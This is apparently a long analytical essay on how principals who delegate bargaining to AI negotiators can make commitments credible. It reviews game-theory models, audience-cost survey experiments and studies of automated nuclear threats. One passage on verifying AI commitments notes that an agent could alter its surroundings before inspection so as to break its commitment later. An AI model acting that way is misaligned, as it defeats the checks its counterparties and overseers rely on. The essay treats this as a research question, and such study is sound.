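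The carmaker is in a weaker position than the buyer in any of these examples. It needs nobody's consent to change its negotiator's limit, and it can learn everything the negotiator knows by reading the logs. To regain some ability to commit, it could require its board to approve any change. The bank example suggests that this would work better if the board did not follow the talks. Directors would probably approve $115 if they knew that the supplier was about to walk away, but they might not if they knew only that the purchasing department wanted more money.

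### Hiding a revision

The carmaker cannot easily have a limit that is both believable and painless to abandon. If it can change its negotiator's limit secretly, it loses little by doing so, but a supplier who knows this has no reason to believe that $105 is final. If suppliers can see every change, they have more reason to believe the $105, but the carmaker has more to lose by raising it.

A concession is also hard to hide from the supplier, because the carmaker can end the deadlock only by offering more money, and the supplier will see the $115 offer whatever it knows about the software. The offer may look like ordinary haggling if the $105 limit was private, but if the carmaker had announced $105 as final, it is a retreat, even if the supplier never learns who or what caused it.

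The carmaker has a better chance of hiding the concession from its forty other suppliers. The United States did something like this in 1962, when it secretly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. But the supplier that got $115 has to keep quiet, and it may want something in return.

In practice, others may not notice a revision. Take the earlier example of two principals dividing a prize of 100, in which a principal with a credibility cost of 60 never revised. If others have a one in two chance of noticing, the expected cost falls to 30, and the principal should revise unless the rival is at least 29 per cent likely to give way. If the chance is one in ten, that threshold rises to 63 per cent. The calculation leaves out how observers respond if they know that most revisions go unnoticed. They will give little weight to a clean record, so the principal has less reputation to lose.

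In a 1995 model by Kyle Bagwell, one player commits to an action and the other observes it with a small chance of error. Even this small chance can remove all the commitment's value if neither player randomises. A supplier who is already sure that the carmaker's real limit is $115 will dismiss a report of $105 as a mistake, so the carmaker gains nothing by actually setting the limit at $105.

### Hidden resolve

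Rivals may also be unsure how easily a particular principal would give in. One carmaker might revise its negotiator's commitments after a week, while another would hold out for a year. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies principals who differ in how tempted they are to break their promises. If outsiders cannot see the difference, every principal does only as well as the least committed one would if everyone knew how committed it was.

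In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. The borrower then either repays or defaults, and if the borrower defaults, a court gives the investor the borrower's assets. A borrower known to have assets of 0.75 can credibly offer 50 per cent interest and gains 0.25, while one known to have assets of 0.24 can credibly offer only 20 per cent and gains 0.16. If the investor cannot tell the two borrowers apart, both gain 0.16.

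The borrower with few assets would copy a 50 per cent offer, take the larger loan and default, so the better-backed borrower cannot distinguish itself by making that offer. The two also cannot settle on a shared rate if only one of them intends to repay. The borrower who intends to repay would do better by offering a slightly lower rate. The other would not follow, because it would get a smaller loan and save nothing on interest it never pays. Li assumes that the investor works this out and believes whoever offers the lower rate. The shared rate therefore cannot last, and both borrowers end up offering only what the weaker one could honour.

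Li concludes that only measures that improve the worst case have any value. By this logic, a carmaker that would hold firm gains nothing from its resolve if suppliers cannot distinguish it from one that would give in at once. An auditor's certificate that nobody can change the negotiator's instructions for 30 days would help, because it rules out the quickest retreats. However, Li's principals make promises rather than demands and deal with each investor only once. The opposite conclusion holds in earlier models of repeated relationships, so a carmaker with a long record among its suppliers may benefit from its resolve.

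### Routine updates and tougher terms

Software also changes for reasons unrelated to a dispute. Suppose suppliers can see that the carmaker has installed a new version of its negotiator, but not what changed. If routine updates arrive in 30 per cent of weeks and the carmaker deliberately softens its position in another 2 per cent, a new version has only a one in sixteen chance of being a concession. The carmaker could wait for the next update and soften its position then, with little risk that suppliers would recognise the concession. But a routine update might accidentally make the negotiator concede sooner, and suppliers might conclude that stalling had worked.

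The carmaker could avoid this confusion by announcing that it will keep the same version until the talks end. Any later change would then be easy to notice, which would make the $105 limit more believable and give the carmaker more to lose by revising it.

A revision can also harden a position, for instance by withdrawing an offer that the other side has just accepted. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, ask whether a government would do this, given that acceptance may reveal how badly the other side wants to avoid war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost the proposer 10 and the other country either 10 or 30. If the proposer thinks 30 is more likely, it does best to demand 80. The other country accepts if its cost is 30, since it expects only 20 from fighting, and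 fights if its cost is 10.

The proposer therefore learns from acceptance that it faces the weaker opponent. But 80 was already the most that this opponent would concede, so the proposer has no reason to withdraw the offer and ask for more. Fey and colleagues point out that observers would see no retractions in this model whether retraction was allowed or impossible. Similarly, if principals rarely revise an AI negotiator's commitments in mid-dispute, that alone does not show that they fear losing credibility, because they may have nothing to gain from revising them.

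The result depends on what the two sides do not know, which in a crisis is how costly war would be. Fey and colleagues contrast this with Hart and Tirole's 1988 rental model, in which a tenant who accepts a high rent reveals how much the property is worth to them. The landlord can then raise the next rent, so tenants are wary of accepting. A supplier who accepts $105 may similarly reveal that its costs are low. If it expects the carmaker to retrain its negotiator to demand $102 in the next contract, it has reason to refuse $105 now. Regularly retraining a negotiator to demand better terms could therefore cause deadlock, even though no one would mistake the tougher demands for weakness.

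### Negotiators whom the principal can remove

The power to replace a negotiator can prolong disputes for reasons unrelated to credibility. Hwang (2025), in *Bargaining on Behalf of Others and How to Fix It*, models principals who want tough agents but cannot see how well an agent tolerates a long dispute. The principals may therefore remove agents who do not bargain aggressively. Agents may then hold out to keep their jobs, even when they think this harms the principal. Hwang applies the model to strikes and to political gridlock, such as the 35-day American government shutdown that began in 2018 and cost about $3 billion in lost output.

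A similar problem can arise even if an AI negotiator does not value its job. If the carmaker's engineers replace every version that seems to concede early and keep those that seem tough, after a few rounds they may be left with a negotiator that holds out longer than is good for the firm.

A principal may also bypass its negotiator and settle the matter itself. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina 2021) models a principal that decides in each period whether to bargain directly or to use an agent who knows more about the cost of an agreement. In some equilibria, agreement is delayed because the opponent can wait for the principal to take over and settle at once. The principal would do better if it could promise never to step in.

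Kosterina suggests that the model fits the talks over Iran's nuclear programme. The talks made little progress while Iran's negotiators closely shared the views of its Supreme Leader, but led to a deal in 2015, after Hassan Rouhani became president and appointed a new foreign minister. This is weak evidence, since much else changed in those years.

Kosterina's model supports the worry that suppliers might learn from an override to ask for the manager. Even if the carmaker never revises its negotiator, suppliers have little reason to settle with the negotiator at $105 when a manager may soon offer $115. The model assumes that the principal knows less than the agent, so the effect could be smaller if the manager has read the negotiator's logs.

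### Can one AI system verify another's commitments?

In the models above, the principal has little control over what its rival can see. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä asks whether advanced AI systems could deliberately make their commitments visible to one another. Early writers on AI safety often imagined that such systems would read each other's source code. Leskelä doubts this would work for systems built with current methods, which may be as opaque as human brains. An agent could also change its surroundings before being inspected so that it could break its commitment later.

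Leskelä considers several alternatives. The parties could jointly build a much more powerful system to check everyone's intentions, though it might cost more than the resulting agreements are worth. They could rely on chains of trust, in which A trusts B because they share components and B trusts C because of past dealings. Or they could use simple automatic devices that are easy to understand, but these are too crude for most contracts.

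Leskelä also expects cooperative commitments to be easier to verify than threats. Verification takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help make it credible. For example, the carmaker could offer to prove that its negotiator cannot go above $105, and the supplier could decline to look. Simple destructive threats may be an exception, because they need little explanation. Better visibility does not always help. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites 2023 work on agents that can simulate one another at a cost. Simulation helped them cooperate when distrust was the only obstacle, but it could leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

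A more recent proposal avoids the need to understand the agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) run the agent inside a program called the Airlock, which controls everything the contract covers. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. Both parties can check remotely which version of the Airlock is running. In one example, a travel agency's AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel lacks the required rating of 7 out of 10.

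A carmaker could use such a system to show that its negotiator will not agree to more than $105 before a certain date. But the Airlock controls only what passes through it, so a manager could still phone the supplier and offer $115. To prevent that, the carmaker would have to deposit money that it would forfeit by paying more through any channel. The deposit would work like the bet on the house, and someone other than the supplier would have to hold it, since the supplier would waive the forfeit to get $115.

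### Rules for revision agreed in advance

A principal could also publish a rule for when it will revise its negotiator. A revision under the rule looks more like weakness if the rival can trigger it. If the carmaker announces that its limit will rise to $115 after two weeks of deadlock, the supplier will wait two weeks. The carmaker keeps its word when it pays $115, but it was never really committed to $105. If the limit rises only when the market price of lithium does, the supplier cannot trigger the increase by stalling, so the higher offer gives it little reason to think the carmaker has become less firm.

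Other rules leave the demands alone and make deadlock less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the term safe Pareto improvement for a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side better off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives an example in which the parties replace their dispute with a "token" version. An outcome worth v to a party in the original dispute is worth 0.6v + 2 in the token version, so an outcome worth 0 becomes worth 2, and one worth 4 becomes worth 4.4. Each side still ranks the outcomes the same way and has the same reasons to hold out or give way, but every possible result is better for both.

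In the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, the two sides use renegotiation programs to agree to fight without a doomsday device. Each program's fallback applies only if talks fail and the other side has adopted a similar program. The carmaker and supplier might keep their demands of $105 and $115 but agree that if they deadlock, deliveries will continue for three months at last year's price.

But a comfortable fallback can make both sides more willing to hold out, so deadlock could become more common even though each deadlock does less damage. In the earlier example of dividing 100, a principal with no credibility cost held out only if its rival was at least 71 per cent likely to give way. If deadlock is worth 20 to each side instead of nothing, that threshold falls to 60 per cent, and the rival's falls from 60 to 33 per cent.

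According to the agenda, the parties must bargain as if the fallback did not exist. One proposed test, participation independence, requires each side to make the same demand it would have made if the other had refused to take part. A stricter test, foreknowledge independence, requires each side to make the demand it would have made if it had known of that refusal beforehand. A party that demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50 had it known the rival would refuse, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers have not settled which test rivals would insist on. Under either test, a principal who can quietly retrain its negotiator could promise to ignore the fallback and then raise its demands because of it. The arrangement therefore needs the same kind of verification as an ordinary commitment.

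In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied players who submit programs that can read each other's code. They proved that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Each is then guaranteed at least the payoff from its worst efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. This guarantee is valuable if conflict would be worse than surrender, as in a war. It does little for the carmaker, because its worst efficient deal, a price of $120, is worth no more to it than no contract.

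The proof assumes that the players choose their programs independently, and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program. Two firms already in deadlock meet neither condition. If the carmaker then proposes a fallback, the supplier may infer that the carmaker fears running out of batteries, and hold out for more.

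## Survey experiments on leaders who back down

In a formal model, the modeller sets the penalty for backing down. Political scientists have tried to measure part of that penalty by asking ordinary people what they think of a leader who makes a threat and then drops it. Most of these experiments concern Fearon's audience costs, which come from the leader's own public. The carmaker cares more about what its suppliers would conclude if it backed down, but far fewer experiments have tested how rivals see a retreat.

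In nearly all the experiments, participants read about an invented international crisis, and the researchers randomly vary what the leader says and does. Because the versions are assigned at random, a clear difference in approval between two large groups almost certainly comes from the difference between the stories. Historical cases rarely allow such a clean comparison. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) point out in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for dropping a threat are less likely to make it, so the heaviest penalties rarely show up in real crises.

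### The penalty at home

The first direct evidence came from *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007). American participants read about a country invading its neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and then sent none. The United States stays out in both versions, so the difference in approval measures the effect of the empty threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for the president who made the threat. Tomz found a penalty under a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

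The equivalent comparison in business would be between two carmakers that both end up paying $115 a pack, where only one had announced that $105 was its final offer.

The penalty also appears outside the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated an American experiment from Kertzer and Brutger's *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) with about 2,000 people in each of seven democracies. An empty threat lowered approval of the leader by an average of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, ranging from 0.29 in India to 0.91 in Germany. The drop in the United States was 0.64 points, less than half the 1.36 points in the original experiment, which had only 451 participants in this comparison. The new version also differed slightly because it did not mention the leader's party. The direction of the effect still looks much more certain than its size.

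Party loyalty does not seem to protect a leader who backs down. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that Republicans and Democrats punished an empty threat about equally, and that naming the president in the story made little difference.

### Disliking the threat and disliking the retreat

Kertzer and Brutger distinguish two reasons voters might dislike a president who threatens force and then backs down. The belligerence cost comes from making the threat, and the inconsistency cost comes from failing to follow through. An experiment that compares an empty threat with no threat at all measures the two costs combined.

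The distinction matters for a principal deciding whether to revise its AI negotiator. Once the carmaker has announced $105, any supplier who resents aggressive ultimatums already resents this one, and paying $115 will not undo that. Only the inconsistency cost depends on what the carmaker does next. An experiment can isolate this cost only if it includes a leader who makes the threat and carries it out.

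Levy and colleagues included such a leader in an experiment with 2,226 Americans recruited online in 2014. They also included presidents who promised to stay out of the conflict and then went in.

| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given | Participants who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
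| The US would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | None | 53% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

Approval of the president was 22 points lower after an empty threat than after staying out from the start. Carrying out the threat brought no penalty, since 53 per cent approved of that president. On these figures, the whole penalty comes from inconsistency. But participants who wanted to help the invaded country may have approved of the troops while disliking the ultimatum, so the comparison could hide some penalty for belligerence. In the seven-country study, belligerence lowered approval in some countries and raised it in others.

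A president who has already made the threat can retreat, with 29 per cent approval, or send troops, with 53 per cent. Participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment never learned how the fighting went or how many soldiers died, so the 53 per cent is weak evidence of how the public would judge a war that went badly or killed many soldiers. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the penalty for retreat with the political damage of going to war, so they measured approval after every outcome, including war. The same objection applies to a deadlock between AI negotiators. The carmaker's shareholders may dislike a retreat to $115, but they might dislike an idle factory more.

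The presidents who promised to stay out and then went in resemble a principal that hardens its negotiator's position. Their approval was 12 points lower than that of presidents who threatened force and used it. But when *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2021, only the presidents who dropped a threat lost support. The public may not object to inconsistency as such. Alternatively, people may take a promise to stay out to mean staying out for now, a possibility Levy and colleagues raise. If so, a carmaker that wants to be free to change its $105 limit should describe it as its current limit, though suppliers would then have less reason to believe it is final.

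Researchers also disagree about why people punish retreat. In Tomz's experiment, 72 per cent of participants said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another, and most were concerned about the country's reputation for resolve. But these may be respectable reasons that people give for a simpler reaction. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a Duck of Minerva blog post by researchers who tested this, describes an experiment that gave Americans the usual story about either their own president or the leader of a named foreign country. If people punish retreat to protect their own country's reputation, they should not mind when a foreign leader backs down, but participants disapproved of that too.

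Another possible explanation for the penalty is that an empty threat looks like poor judgement. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, argue that earlier explanations mixed up inconsistency, belligerence and incompetence. But when Levy and colleagues asked follow-up questions, they found that worries about whether other countries would believe future American threats and promises explained more of the penalty than doubts about the president's competence.

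The case for holding out at $105 depends on which explanation is right. Holding out preserves suppliers' trust if backing down would make them doubt the carmaker's word, but it only prolongs the mistake if shareholders think that announcing $105 was one.

### Excuses and new information

In Levy and colleagues' experiment, approval of the president's retreat rose from 29 to 65 per cent when participants read that the president had received new information showing that involvement was not in the American interest, and that military experts agreed. This was the largest effect in the experiment, and it put approval 14 points above that of a president who had stayed out all along.

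The treatment came from an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in which 33 per cent approved of a president who never got involved and 39 per cent approved of one who made a threat and then dropped it because of new information. That difference was too small to rule out chance. A later survey by Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more.

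Even a thin excuse can help a leader who backs down. Evers and colleagues found that presidents could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest.

The principal of an AI negotiator can nearly always find some new information to justify a revision. The carmaker could say that lithium prices have risen or that its engineers have found an error in the negotiator's cost estimates, but a supplier would have only the carmaker's word for it. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, participants have no reason to doubt the new information, because the story itself states that the president received it.

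An excuse can also satisfy the public at home while confirming a rival's suspicions. If the president announces that the conflict is not in the American interest, American voters may think the decision prudent. But the invading country learns that the United States cares less than it claimed, which helps it decide whether to invade somewhere else. Similarly, a purchasing manager might tell the board that the factory cannot run without these batteries. The board would probably then agree to pay $115, but the supplier would have a reason to ask for $118.

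A software fault is a better excuse to give a rival, because it concerns the negotiator and doesn't reveal how badly the carmaker needs batteries. None of these experiments tested this kind of excuse.

People are also less charitable about unexplained retreats than about unexplained escalation. Among participants who read no explanation, the share who thought the president had probably received new information was 8 percentage points higher when the president had intervened after promising to stay out than when the president had dropped a threat. A principal that softens its negotiator's position without explanation may therefore get less benefit of the doubt than one that hardens it.

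### What a rival concludes

An audience cost can make a threat believable only if the other side knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada tested this with 1,404 Americans in October 2025 (*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, 2026). In their scenario, Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. In some versions, Country A's leader threatens to remove the base by force. The United States says the base will stay, and Country A does nothing.

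The American participants then guessed how Country A's own people would judge their leader. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower if the leader had made an empty threat than if the leader had made no threat. Whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship made no significant difference. People apparently expect a retreat to embarrass a leader even where the public cannot vote the leader out. They might expect the same of a firm, though the experiment did not include firms.

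Before telling participants that Country A would do nothing, Takei and colleagues asked them how likely an attack was if the Americans did not withdraw. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points when Country A was a democracy and 23.7 when it was a dictatorship. Participants therefore took threats seriously, but this may not have been because they thought the leader feared the public at home. They may have thought the leader would lose credibility abroad, or treated the threat as a sign of what Country A wanted.

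If audience costs were the main reason people believe threats, public threats should be much more believable than private ones. Takei tested this in an earlier experiment, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), which varied several features of countries at once and asked American participants which countries would stand firm in a crisis. Both kinds of threat made a country seem more likely to stand firm, but public threats worked only slightly better. A carmaker that tells one supplier privately that $105 is final may therefore gain most of the credibility it would get from telling all forty-one, while still being able to back down more easily.

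Spending money to show resolve may work less well. Takei and colleagues describe an experiment by Kai Quek (2016) in which people with more resolve were more willing to pay extra to signal it, but paying did not change whether others found their threats credible. A carmaker that spends heavily on training a tough negotiator might likewise fail to convince its suppliers of its resolve.

These experiments did not test what happens after a leader backs down. Levy and colleagues asked Americans to guess whether other countries would believe their president in future, and Takei and colleagues asked the target's public to guess at opinion in the threatening country. Neither study asked people in the threatened country whether they would demand more after the threat proved empty, which is what a principal most needs to know before revising its negotiator's commitments.

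### The leader, the country or the model

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Renshon, Dafoe and Huth asked whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a country or to the person leading it. They ran one survey experiment with an abstract dispute and another about a conflict between the United States and Iran. They found large reputations for countries and moderate ones for leaders. A leader's reputation mattered more when the leader had more influence over policy.

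A leader's reputation as a hawk or dove can also change how a rival interprets a concession. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, asked Americans about conciliatory gestures in a military rivalry with Russia in the Arctic. Participants generally thought foreign hawks were less sincere than foreign doves who made the same gestures. When the United States had the stronger forces, participants were more willing to return a dove's gesture than a hawk's.

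Whether people would think about an AI model and its principal in this way is an open question. If they did, a supplier would attach the reputation to whoever it believed controlled the offers. Suppose the carmaker has used the same negotiator for three years and has never been known to interfere. Suppliers may then think of the model as tough and have no particular opinion of the managers. If the carmaker installs a different model, suppliers can infer little from the old one's record about how the new one will behave, so the carmaker loses the benefit of the old model's reputation.

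The replacement also shows suppliers that the managers are in charge. Suppliers are likely to blame the carmaker for the retreat, because the carmaker chose it, and to expect the same managers to step in when the next model reaches deadlock. Replacing a political leader is different, because a new president may not be bound by the old one's threats, and voters or a constitution usually decide when the old one leaves. A carmaker can choose to replace its negotiator because the talks are going badly.

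Unlike a head of government, the same model may also represent two firms. A supplier that has seen a model back down when negotiating for one client might expect it to back down for another. That expectation is more reasonable if the model's behaviour comes mostly from its training than if it comes mostly from each client's instructions, which the supplier usually cannot see.

The results on hawks also suggest that if a negotiator known for toughness suddenly offers $115, the supplier may look for a catch in the delivery terms. A principal that really wants a settlement might do better to switch openly to a milder model, though this would put its reputation for resolve at greater risk.

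An experiment could test much of this cheaply. Participants would read that a firm's AI negotiator made a final offer and later raised it. The researchers would vary whether the software conceded on its own, a manager overrode it, or the firm retrained it, and whether the firm still uses the same model. Participants would then rate how likely the firm would be to stick to its next final offer.

### From a questionnaire to a decision

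The surveys probably show the penalty for backing down at its largest. Ryan Brutger, in an appendix to experiments on compromise in bargaining, writes that participants are especially likely to punish the leader because they read about the threat and the retreat almost together. In a real dispute, weeks of other news may separate the two. The carmaker's suppliers are perhaps between survey participants and the public in a real dispute, since they have their own orders to worry about but also keep records of past offers.

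Members of the public answered these surveys, but officials and executives make the decisions. Some evidence suggests that the two groups think alike. Takei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Joshua Kertzer and others, in which most findings from the American public about what signals resolve also held for members of Israel's parliament. But they also cite work by Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that experienced leaders rely more on their own beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. An experienced buyer at the battery supplier may likewise rely more on an opinion of the carmaker formed years ago than on the carmaker's signals during the dispute.

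Some participants think of real countries even when a survey leaves the countries unnamed. In a survey experiment on support for war across Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine, *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* (2023) found that about 20 per cent of participants did so. The same could easily happen with stories about leaders who back down, and participants would then be judging real leaders as well as invented ones.

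A more serious gap is between approval and action, since a president can lose 22 points of approval for one decision and still win the next election if voters care more about the economy. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that find signs of audience costs, but conclude that there is less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to keep a leader from backing down. They also suggest that states could signal resolve through automated systems, an idea other researchers have tested with threats delegated to machines.

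Trade policy gives a reason for similar caution. *Trade Rage*, by Casler and Clark (2021), opens with an American president who on 1 December postponed a threatened tariff increase until at least early March, and by 25 February had extended the deadline indefinitely. Casler and Clark found it puzzling that a president would repeatedly make public economic threats and carry out only some of them if the public punishes leaders who back down. The president may have expected little punishment, or may have thought backing down was worth the punishment.

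Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by surveying the public, because participants judge a leader's decision without having a factory to keep open or a next negotiation to protect. To learn whether a manager would leave an AI negotiator's demand at $105 for fear of looking weak, researchers would have to give managers similar stakes and let them change the demand.

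## Survey experiments on threats handed to a machine

A president who has threatened war can still decide not to fight, and the other side knows it. A government could try to give up that choice by letting a computer carry out the threat. If this makes the threat more believable, the government loses some of that credibility when it reveals that it can still change what the computer does.

The closest test is *Out of the Loop* (2025), in which the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz asked members of the British public and Members of Parliament about an imaginary Russian nuclear threat, and varied whether Vladimir Putin or a computer would decide whether to launch. The journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), reports the same three studies but moves one of the threats to an appendix.

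A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate may well be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be close to suicidal. A computer doesn't weigh the consequences unless somebody programs it to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected an automatic launch system to commit a leader to a threat more firmly than a public promise does, much as a driver in a game of chicken could win by throwing away the steering wheel. They acknowledge that people still have to build the system, switch it on and choose not to use any override it has.

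An automatic launch system is much simpler than an AI negotiator, since it makes no offers and has only one threat to carry out. But a supplier facing the carmaker's negotiator, like NATO in these studies, has to judge whether a machine will carry out a threat that its owner might not.

### Three ways to threaten NATO

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding large parts of the east, and Putin is still in power. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend.

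Every participant first read an ambiguous threat in which Putin warned NATO not to fire missiles or send strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and pointed out that Russia's radar and satellites could detect such an attack. He did not mention nuclear weapons.

Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the first study, half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its sensors detected an attack, and that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin.

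In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on. Participants therefore had proof that a real rival would probably lack. In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that a state would be very unlikely to share the source code of such a system, because its enemy might find a weakness in the code. If automation makes threats more effective, a state also has reason to pretend to have automated them. The carmaker's supplier would have similar proof only if an auditor it trusted had certified that the negotiator could not go above $105.

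Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measures how credible the threat was. They also rated their support for crossing it, which measures how well the threat worked.

| Study | Participants | Did they read who had the final decision? | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect of automation on support for crossing the red line |
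|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 UK adults | Yes | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 UK adults | No | Higher | No significant difference |
| 3, October 2024 | 117 MPs | No | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |

### What the public believed

In the first study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would make the final decision. But under either threat, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia.

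Making the threat explicit also had a large effect. After the ambiguous threat, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit one. This comparison is less reliable than the one between Putin and the computer, because everyone read the ambiguous threat first and may have become more alarmed just from reading the story again. Still, it suggests that a carmaker could gain much credibility by stating plainly that $105 is final, whether a person or a machine is bargaining for it.

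An increase of 12 points would matter to a rival that was close to conceding. In the earlier example of dividing a prize of 100, a rival with no credibility cost held out if it thought the principal was at least 60 per cent likely to back down. A rival that put the chance at 65 per cent would hold out, but would concede if automation lowered its estimate to 53 per cent. A rival that started at 90 per cent would hold out either way. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes they found "meaningful but modest".

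The increase may not show that participants thought the computer was firmer than Putin, because automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would launch by accident, even if NATO stayed out, by more than 13 points. Obeying the threat helps NATO only if it makes a launch less likely, and automation seems to have raised the perceived danger of obeying and defying it by about the same amount. On those figures, participants had no more reason to obey the computer than to obey Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself persuade a country to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the system off.

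The carmaker's equivalent of an accidental launch is an AI negotiator breaking off talks because it misread a delivery date. A supplier who expects such errors has less to gain from accepting $105, because the deal might collapse anyway.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to provoke a stronger reaction than a human one. Compared with the human threat, it did not significantly increase how threatening Russia seemed, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. Both kinds of explicit threat increased all three compared with the ambiguous threat, so automation may have had little room to increase them further.

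### Why MPs gave way to a threat they did not find more credible

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under human control and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Although the last two estimates are nearly the same, support for crossing the red line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten MPs out of 117.

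How much of this came from automation depends on the measure. When MPs are counted as either for or against crossing the line, support was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one, and automation accounts for about two thirds of that difference. On the full seven-point scale, support was 0.56 points lower, and automation accounts for about a third. With so few participants, a handful of MPs moving from mild support to neutrality could produce this pattern.

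The MPs' fear of accidents doesn't explain the result either. They put the risk of an accidental launch at 26.3 per cent under human control and 28.2 per cent under automation, a difference that could be due to chance.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because the technology was new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with a person. When one possible outcome is nuclear war, greater uncertainty can make caution attractive. Alternatively, MPs may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automatic launch system.

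The first explanation probably does not apply to a battery contract, because the supplier can at worst lose the sale and can estimate that loss fairly well. The second might apply. A sales manager who gives in to another manager may look weak, but one who gives in to a machine can tell the board that there was nobody to persuade. This would lower the rival's penalty for conceding. In the example of dividing 100, reducing that penalty from 20 to nothing raised the rival's threshold for holding out from 20 to 60 per cent. Handing a demand to a machine might therefore help a principal even if it made the demand no more believable.

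The excuse works only while the board believes it. If the carmaker is known to have revised its negotiator before, the board will ask why the sales manager didn't phone the carmaker.

### The sentence about who decides

In the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence giving the computer the final decision, which they thought was strong language because a real system might well include an override. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

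This could mean that a threat loses some force when people suspect someone can stop it. The carmaker would then gain less from its negotiator than it hoped, because suppliers know an engineer can change 105 to 115.

But the comparison is weak evidence for this. Schwartz and Horowitz gave the two wordings to different groups five months apart, rather than assigning them at random within one study. The effect on willingness to defy the threat was in the same direction both times, and an effect that misses statistical significance may be at least as large as one that reaches it. The later wording dropped both sentences, so any real change could also have come from respondents no longer reading that Putin was in charge of the human version.

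Participants in the second study did not read that an override existed, either. They still read that the response would be completely automated, and many may have assumed that nobody could stop it. The effect on credibility may not have shrunk. Schwartz and Horowitz's later essay gives a figure of over 13 points for a survey of more than 1,000 British citizens. That figure fits the second study better than the first. The MPs, who also read the shorter wording, were less willing to defy the automated threat.

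A proper test would randomly assign people to read that nobody can stop the computer, that Putin can stop it, or nothing about whether it can be stopped. Another group could read that Putin had switched off a similar system during an earlier crisis. That group would be in the position most like that of a supplier who has already seen the carmaker revise its negotiator.

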